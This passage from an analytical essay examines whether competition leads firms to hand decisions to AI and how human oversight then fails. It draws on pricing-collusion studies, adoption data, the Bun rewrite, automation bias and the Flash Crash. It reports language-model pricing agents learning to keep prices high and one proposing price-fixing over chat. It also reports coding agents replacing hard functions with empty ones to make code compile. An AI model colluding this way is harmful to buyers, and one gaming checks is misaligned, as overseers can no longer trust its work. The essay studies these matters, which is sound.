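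Firms already use software to make many pricing decisions. Economists have studied the results closely because the programs might keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road pay £1 for each litre they sell. Competition keeps their price at £1.10, so drivers buy 100 litres an hour and the stations make £10 an hour between them. If both charged £1.50, drivers would buy only 80 litres, but the stations would make £40. Drivers would pay £32 more for those 80 litres and lose about £4 of benefit from the 20 litres they no longer buy, assuming that demand falls steadily as the price rises. The stations would gain £30 and the drivers would lose £36. A program that measures profit would record a large improvement, but the change fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test because the stations' gain is too small to compensate the drivers.

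Normally each station has a reason to undercut the other. At £1.50 they each make £20 an hour, but one that dropped to £1.49 would take nearly all the trade and make almost £40. Now suppose the other station always responds by going down to £1.10 for a while, which leaves each with £5 an hour. The undercutter gains about £20 once and then loses £15 for every hour the retaliation lasts, so two hours are enough to make undercutting unprofitable. The stations can therefore keep the price at £1.50 without ever speaking to each other.

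Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market, with no means of communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation and improves those estimates by trial and error. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when costs, demand and the number of sellers changed.

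This is harder to establish outside a simulation. The main field evidence comes from a 2024 study of petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but stations there did not announce when they adopted it, so the economists looked for abrupt changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it changed them. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a program that merely forecast demand better should have helped a lone station too. But the economists had to infer which stations had adopted it and could not see inside the programs, so they could not show how prices rose.

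Critics of the simulations have doubted that a real firm would use such programs, which need long and costly training and are easy for a competitor to exploit. The results also depend on how much the programs experiment and on whether rivals run the same one. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran every pairing of seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended close to the competitive level. Programs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to reach that level, which is more than 1,600 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Competition was weaker in Calvano and colleagues' market, where some customers stay with a more expensive seller, so the two findings do not contradict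 each other.

### Language models as price setters

Language models have neither of these drawbacks, since they come already trained and can handle many kinds of task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model set a price for one firm in each of 300 rounds, then received every firm's price and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers instructed it in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation or telling it that its rival was a computer. Prices still rose quickly and consistently above the competitive level.

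The wording of the instructions strongly affected the results. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without any view on collusion.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the models avoided cutting prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run that warned against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had without the passage, so concern about price wars was a cause of the high prices. The main results held when the firms used different pricing programs and when the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, a newer model.

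Other experiments have produced similar behaviour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents whose only goal was to maximise their own profit, and which could message each other through an optional chat channel. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", which would be price-fixing if human traders did it.

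The newest work makes the result look more fragile. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In the first, the model received the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Two such models kept prices high, even in the market where the seller with the lowest price gets every sale. In the second, the model received a summary of its past results and, every 25 rounds, gave a probability for each possible price. With two of these models, prices fell nearly to the competitive level. The second method also costs much less to run because it calls the model far less often. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to price just below it, and both charged more than cost.

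A regulator who read only the instructions and the name of the model would therefore miss much of what determines the price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the question of whether high prices survive when sellers differ in their models, instructions and information, as they do in real markets. It also notes that firms began using language models for pricing too recently to have produced large-scale public data. Nobody yet knows how often the laboratory result occurs in practice, although Fish and colleagues report that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools of this kind.

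These experiments are good evidence that competing programs can produce a result nobody ordered. They are weaker evidence that competition makes firms hand the decision to programs, because the researchers made that choice themselves. Bichler and colleagues come closest to addressing that question. Their language-model agents earned more than the standard programs they faced, largely by adapting while the others were still experimenting, although the advantage mostly disappeared against programs that also used the rival's prices. A seller therefore has some reason to adopt such agents, but can do so and still require human approval. Some commercial designs that Bichler and colleagues describe only prepare a price change for a person to approve.

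High prices may even slow the spread of automation. A petrol station whose costs are 12p a litre higher than its rival's, because a person approves every change, loses money on each sale at £1.10 a litre but makes a comfortable profit at £1.50. If pricing software keeps prices up, firms with slower and more expensive methods can survive beside automated ones, and the pressure described in premise 3 weakens in the markets where buyers are being overcharged.

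### What can weaken the pressure

Drug companies compete to reach the market first but rarely skip safety tests to do so. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who must approve each drug, courts that can award enormous damages, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. Together these raise the minimum standard a company can get away with. Grey and Segerie add that AI development has few such protections so far.

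Regulation can remove the advantage of skipping human checks, so firms don't have to give it up voluntarily. If every firm must have a person sign payments above £10,000, none can gain by leaving out the signature. Critch and Russell compare this to food safety. A little lead in each meal goes unnoticed but does serious damage over the years, so American regulators test for what customers can't detect, and shops have to keep records. The weakness of regulation is that a country's rules apply only within its borders. In one of Critch's stories, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind.

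Liability makes a firm pay for the mistakes that human approval would have caught. In the earlier example, an advantage of 1% a month gave automated firms half the market in 18 years. Suppose that each month one automated firm in fifty makes an error so costly that it loses half its business. The automated firms' size relative to the others is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 each month, so their market share slowly falls. If the law lets them pass most of that loss on to customers or neighbours, they regain their advantage even though they make errors just as often.

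Customers who value human judgement can also pay for it, but only if they can tell whether it was used. An airline passenger can find out whether there is a pilot on board, but someone buying washing powder doesn't know whether a person approved the price and would probably not pay extra to find out.

A firm with few competitors can keep its human approvals, because Alchian's test compares it only with its actual rivals. A monopolist could employ an operator for every chiller without a noticeable loss of market share, and could charge its customers for the operators. Several rivals might get the same freedom by agreeing to keep a person in charge, but agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, for the reason the petrol station example illustrates.

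## Whether gains spread without people reorganising work

A landlord who lets software run the chillers saves electricity the same day, because nothing else in the building has to change. Most work requires more adjustment. If an AI agent writes a program in an hour, somebody may still have to check it, fit it into older software, train the staff and find customers. Premise 3 says that competition leads organisations to let AI act and that the gains then spread. Even if competition does lead organisations to let AI act, the gains could fail to spread if they depend on people first reorganising everything around the AI.

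### Electric motors and half a process

American factories in the 1880s typically ran on one large steam engine. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

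The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. They supplied just over half by about 1920, and factory productivity surged in the following decade.

A much better machine can make little difference to a process if it speeds up only part of it. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Branwen applied this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to the delay from human approval, but it also applies to everything else an organisation does. Suppose a software team needs five days to write a new feature and five more to review, test and release it.

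| Writing | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | none |
| 0.5 days | 5 days | 5.5 days | 1.8 times |
| 0.05 days | 5 days | 5.05 days | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 days | 2.5 days | 3 days | 3.3 times |

If writing takes up half of a team's process, making it ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. A second tenfold improvement in writing adds little, while halving the time for everything else nearly doubles the team's speed. So after the first improvement, the team gains more by changing how it works than by buying a better model.

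### AI as normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will follow a similar course. They separate the invention of methods, the building of products, and adoption, which move at different speeds. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example of each: language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can technically do, because there are limits to how fast institutions, organisations and regulators can change. They also doubt that exam and benchmark scores predict economic effects.

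By "normal" they mean that AI remains something people direct. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and monitoring the results. A normal technology can still be a major one, and the essay counts electricity and the internet as examples.

The history of the electric motor supports that prediction's claim that adoption will be slow, but not its claim that people will keep making the decisions. Factories took forty years to electrify, but almost all of them eventually gave up their line shafts. AI could likewise take decades to spread and still leave people making few of the decisions. Slow adoption does help people keep control, though, because it gives them longer to notice a mistake and change the rules.

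*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. A Substack post with the same title, by oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. So some of their critics accept much of their timetable for the next decade, and the dispute is largely about what comes after.

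### A company that ordered a doubling

Software is a good place to test this, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record nearly everything they do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of code changes each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes, from January 2024 to April 2026.

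The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this came from AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, relative to other developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% result could be due to chance. However, they think both methods understate the gain because it grows with use.

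The order itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. The gain also depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, while the estimate for older projects was 12%, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought gains only after firms had changed their workflows and staff had learned new skills.

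The records suggest that the number of changes did not rise just because developers cut their work into smaller pieces. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while changes per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each change.

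Reviewers then became the bottleneck, because the company had 3.1 times as many changes to review and only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period the company began letting software approve some changes without a person.

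This complicates the claim that slow reorganisation keeps people in charge. The company did have to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but part of that reorganisation was removing people from the process. When human attention is the slowest step, a manager who wants the rest of the gain has an obvious reason to rely on people less. Code quality did not visibly suffer, as developers reversed no larger a share of their changes than before, though this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear.

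Other organisations show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people. The review rate among "fleet operators", the heaviest automators in the data, fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, before agents were in use.

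### From more code to more use

One company's code changes are far from an economy-wide gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with similar developers who had not yet adopted the same tools. Software that completes lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

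Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by "weak links", the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This means that if AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of AI work to human work by only about 0.25%. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights on the two kinds of effort, output is

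*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 10, *Y* rises only to 1.26. Even unlimited AI effort would not raise it noticeably further. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is not far from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise. This is weaker evidence for the bottleneck than it looks. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so even if the software industry were perfectly organised, the extra apps might mostly take users from one another.

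Surveys of whole firms show the same gap between adoption and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of managers in May and June 2026. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit was also flat, at 37%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 3% of respondents were scaling agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in IT. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and respondents were describing their own companies, so the figures more likely overstate the benefits than understate them.

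The US Census Bureau regularly asks a much broader range of firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI therefore grew by about 3% a month, and at that rate half of American firms would use it in a little over three years. That is much faster than the electric motor spread. But a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as an adopter, so the series shows how many firms have started using AI but is weak evidence of how many have let it act or changed their work around it.

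### Agents that do the reorganising

The best reason to doubt that gains from AI will arrive as slowly as those from electricity is that an AI agent might be able to reorganise the workplace, which an electric motor could not do. An agent can read a company's old code, write the software that connects two systems, and draft the training manual. If agents can do most of the work of adapting a company to use them, the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could shrink.

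Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is an example of what this might look like. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from memory-handling mistakes that another language, Rust, catches automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to move all 535,496 lines of code to Rust, and could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release Claude model.

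Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each batch, one copy of Claude wrote the new code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete draft took about two days. None of the code worked yet, so Claude repaired about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling and then fixed the failures in Bun's existing tests.

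The 11 days included several false starts. The agents undid one another's work because they shared the same files. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He read their output for most of the period and changed the instructions whenever the same kind of mistake kept appearing.

Sumner still organised the work, but he did so alone and reorganised it several times, each time within hours. The codebase was large and about five years old, and the experience of He and colleagues' company would suggest a small gain there. The main difference is probably that Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. These did not depend on the programming language, so they could be used to test whether the new program behaved like the old one. That gave the agents an automated evaluator of the kind AlphaEvolve needs. Few hospitals or tax offices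 have comparable tests of whether a new way of working does the same job as the old one. Sumner had also founded the project, so he did not need to persuade a committee.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked part of his account by searching his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. Anthropic had begun shipping the new version in Claude Code on 17 June, about six weeks after Sumner started. On 19 July, about eleven weeks after he started, Bun's ordinary users could still get it only as a preview. Writing the code took 11 days of that time, which suggests that release had become the slow part here too.

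### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Human reorganisation would matter least if AI could improve itself without waiting for the rest of the economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the companies add no more researchers or computers. Better models help researchers find better training methods, which produce better models. Whether the loop feeds itself depends on three numbers multiplied together:

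- how much training methods improve for each increase in research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much one extra point of AI capability adds to research effort
- how much capability rises as training methods improve, about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each unit of improvement on a logarithmic scale

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research for each point of capability. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

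Nobody has measured that number directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude gained 16 points over the same period, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4). The product is about 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. In a simplified version of the model, one improvement leads to a second that is 0.59 times as large, then a third that is 0.34 times as large as the first, and so on. Each improvement is smaller than the last, and all of them together add up to about 2.4 times the first.

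Staff would have needed to become about nine times as productive for the loop to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high an estimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2–4% a point. But these are averages over more than a year, and the most recent gains may be larger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the researchers write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

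Bottlenecks also limit gains inside the laboratory. If training has two equally costly parts and AI improves only one, the total cost can fall by half at most, however good the AI becomes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, to measure how far agents are making only the easy improvements. A METR test suggests that improvements become much harder to make once the easy ones are done. In the test, reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster over 82 steps. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%. The models could spend up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, by contrast, started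 from code that nobody had spent years improving.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not soon make haulage firms or tax offices more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy pays for. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate without similar progress on broad ones, because software can check whether a program runs faster but not whether a negotiation went better. They also cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. People can also still refuse to provide what AI development needs, including sites for data centres. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

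### Signs that the limit has gone

The 2026 evidence is consistent with gains from AI that spread, but arrive later and are smaller than the AI's speed alone would lead us to expect. Better data could show that this is changing.

| Comparison | 2026 evidence | If people's reorganisation no longer set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and releases (Demirer and colleagues) | +180% and +30% | Releases rise almost as fast as coding |
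| First use and later use (He and colleagues) | +12% at once, double after nine months | Most of the gain arrives within weeks |
| New and old code (He and colleagues) | +44% and +12% | About the same gain in both |
| Large and small firms (McKinsey) | 40% and 22% scaling up agents | Small firms catch up without hiring specialists |
| AI research (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 9% more research per point | More than 15% per point |

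The second comparison is probably the most informative. If agents can fit themselves into a company, a firm that adopts them in 2028 should gain nearly as much in its first month as an experienced user does after a year. If people still have to learn and rearrange things first, the delay before firms see the full gains should persist even as the models improve. Researchers would have to compare firms that adopt the same model at different times, because otherwise they could mistake a better model for faster adaptation.

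A narrowing gap between coding and releases would be harder to interpret. Agents might have learned to review, test and integrate code well, or companies might have stopped waiting for people to check the work. Either change would make the gains spread faster and so support premise 3. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many defects turned up months later and whether anyone at the company could still explain the code.

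## What human control requires and how oversight fails

A company whose staff can no longer explain its code may still sell working software at a good profit. Whether its managers have lost control depends on what control is. Premise 4 is that once organisations have widely given AI permission to act, that permission removes the things human control depends on. Testing the premise first requires identifying those things.

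### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that much of the writing on AI and "loss of control" never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not things that would happen anyway. People do not control the sunrise, for example, because it happens whether or not they want it to. A lottery winner has not controlled the draw, because she could not reliably win it again.

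Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or a country, needs four things. For the landlord of the office building, they are:

1. He can set goals and reset them. He chooses 20 degrees, and can choose again if the tenants complain or the price of electricity doubles.
2. He has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Thermometers report the temperature, a person or program picks new settings, the chillers change, and the thermometers show whether that helped.
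3. He has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the building. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. A powerful heater will fail too if its thermostat takes one reading a day.
4. The smaller goals fit the larger ones. Saving electricity helps a landlord who wants a profitable building only as long as the tenants stay.

Control is a matter of degree, and a claim about it makes sense only if it specifies who has control and at what level. If a chiller breaks down, the landlord has lost control of the chiller but perhaps not of the temperature. Chin and colleagues give the example of a lorry driver who drives off with the parcels he was supposed to deliver, which leaves him in control instead of the company.

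None of the four conditions requires a person to approve each action. A delivery company can control its deliveries by setting drivers' routes and pay and checking whether parcels arrive, without deciding when drivers brake. Similarly, a landlord whose software adjusts the chillers every five minutes may control the temperature better than he did when an operator approved each change. Premise 4 would be true and harmless if it meant only that people stop approving individual steps.

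People can also lose control without any machine gaining power over them. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering the same textbook about flies for more than $23 million. He worked out that one seller's software kept setting its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the sellers could no longer sell the book. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

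### More decisions than people can check

The third condition is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states or responses. Suppose 12 kinds of fault can upset the building's temperature, each needs a different remedy, and the operator has only four remedies. She can restore the temperature after at most four of them. More generally, if a given response always has different results for different disturbances, then *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different results, or three here. To hold the building at one temperature, she needs either more remedies or fewer kinds of fault.

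Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could keep a building warm may still let it freeze if someone has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, an operator's authority to reject any setting adds nothing to her capacity in practice if she never uses it.

Oversight depends on how fast software makes decisions, as well as on their range. If software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's decisions takes about 8.3 hours, so the organisation needs more than eight people checking at all times. If only eight are checking, they have to spend less time on each decision as the number of decisions grows.

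| Decisions an hour | Reviewers needed at 30 seconds each | Time per decision with eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 29 seconds |
| 10,000 | 83 | 2.9 seconds |
| 100,000 | 833 | 0.3 seconds |

These reviewers work continuously, without breaks or time off. If staff instead worked 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours would take 35 people for 1,000 decisions an hour and 3,500 for 100,000. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 1.3 million an hour. Checking them all this way would have required more than 11,000 people working at any moment, which is why software did nearly all of the checking.

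Organisations with too few reviewers usually shorten their checks rather than openly stop reviewing. In Hindi's *Green* (2025), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

AI can also overwhelm people from outside by adding to their workload. Fake evidence now takes little effort to produce, but courts still need a lot of effort to determine whether it is genuine. Chin and colleagues report that low-quality papers written with AI have swamped the people who screen research. One large open archive responded by accepting surveys and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had reviewed them. This restored the editors' capacity but slowed down honest researchers who wanted to publish quickly.

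An organisation that replaces people with AI may lose capacity that it later needs. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its staff. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. This is evidence against such losses being permanent, but Klarna could recover because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers. If every company had made the same cut 20 years earlier, there might have been nobody suitable to hire. This is why the word "widely" matters in premise 4.

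### Watching a machine that is usually right

Even when there are enough reviewers and they have enough time, they may miss mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over better evidence, including one's own judgement. In a 2023 experiment, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made its suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

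The software in this experiment was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes at work. But a more reliable system could make the bias worse, since people would have less reason to doubt it. People can also trust a system too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which doctors who have seen a system make mistakes become reluctant to act on its advice.

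Psychologists knew about much of this long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed chemical plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a person was supposed to step in when something went wrong. Designers tended to consider operators unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which were often the hardest.

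Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people do this remaining work badly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

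Taking over is just as difficult. Operators who ran a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that preparation, and may also be out of practice when the plant is behaving strangely and takes more skill than usual to run.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 fits this description closely. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

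Bainbridge's most serious point is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given an impossible task. An organisation usually installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the organisation installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail.

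That is a strong argument against checking decisions one by one, but a weaker one against checking results. A landlord who could never have found the best chiller settings can still read a thermometer. Where results are slow or hard to measure, as with a decision to refuse someone parole, there may be no similar way to check them.

Many laws rely on a person checking each decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can provide this oversight, though the evidence suggests they cannot. He thinks such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by giving the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when it goes wrong.

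A reviewer who catches only some errors is better than none if everything else stays the same, but her presence can also lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, and an agency agrees to use it only because a reviewer will check the rejections. If she catches a fifth of the errors, the agency still wrongly rejects 4% of applicants, which may be much worse than what its staff did before.

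### Skills that people stop using

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The best-known recent test of this concern comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

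In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

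The result is less certain than this interval suggests. Nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have affected the result. Doctors may also have used the software for the patients they were most worried about, leaving easier or healthier cases for the examinations without it. The review found no other study that directly measured such a loss among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a later trial, still called the evidence scarce. Even if the drop is real, it might come from a change in where doctors look on the screen, which retraining could probably correct.

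Randomised trials give firmer evidence of such an effect, though not among doctors. Chin and colleagues cite three trials by Liu and others in which people worked on fractions or reading passages with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. On fractions, these people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often, so part of the gap may be due to lost patience rather than lost skill.

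People can lose a skill without losing control. Few can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made everyone better at lighting fires. The loss matters if the replacement sometimes fails and people then need the old skill at short notice. A pilot whose autopilot fails still has to land the plane, whereas a hospital whose software is down for a day can postpone most colonoscopies.

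### The Flash Crash

People kept the authority to stop trading throughout the Flash Crash of May 2010. According to the joint report that the securities and futures regulators published that September, a fund manager started a program at 2.32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts rise and fall with the shares of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

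High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, as if the market could absorb more, when the high volume was a sign of panic. At 9% of volume, the program would sell 4,500 contracts when 50,000 changed hands in a minute, and 13,500 when 150,000 did.

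Chin and colleagues classify the crash as a feedback loop between ordinary algorithms, without any AI. At the end, the price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds, too fast for people to act. But the fund manager's program had been running for 13 minutes by then, long enough for someone to stop it. Nobody knew it was time to use an off switch, which is the weakness Wiener saw in them, because each firm could see its own trades but not how everyone's programs were affecting each other.

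Many firms did have safeguards, which kept their own positions under control but contributed to a loss of control in the market as a whole. When prices moved too far, the firms' programs stopped trading so that people could find out what was happening. This protected each firm from losses, but it also removed buyers from the market just when they were needed. Some shares then traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

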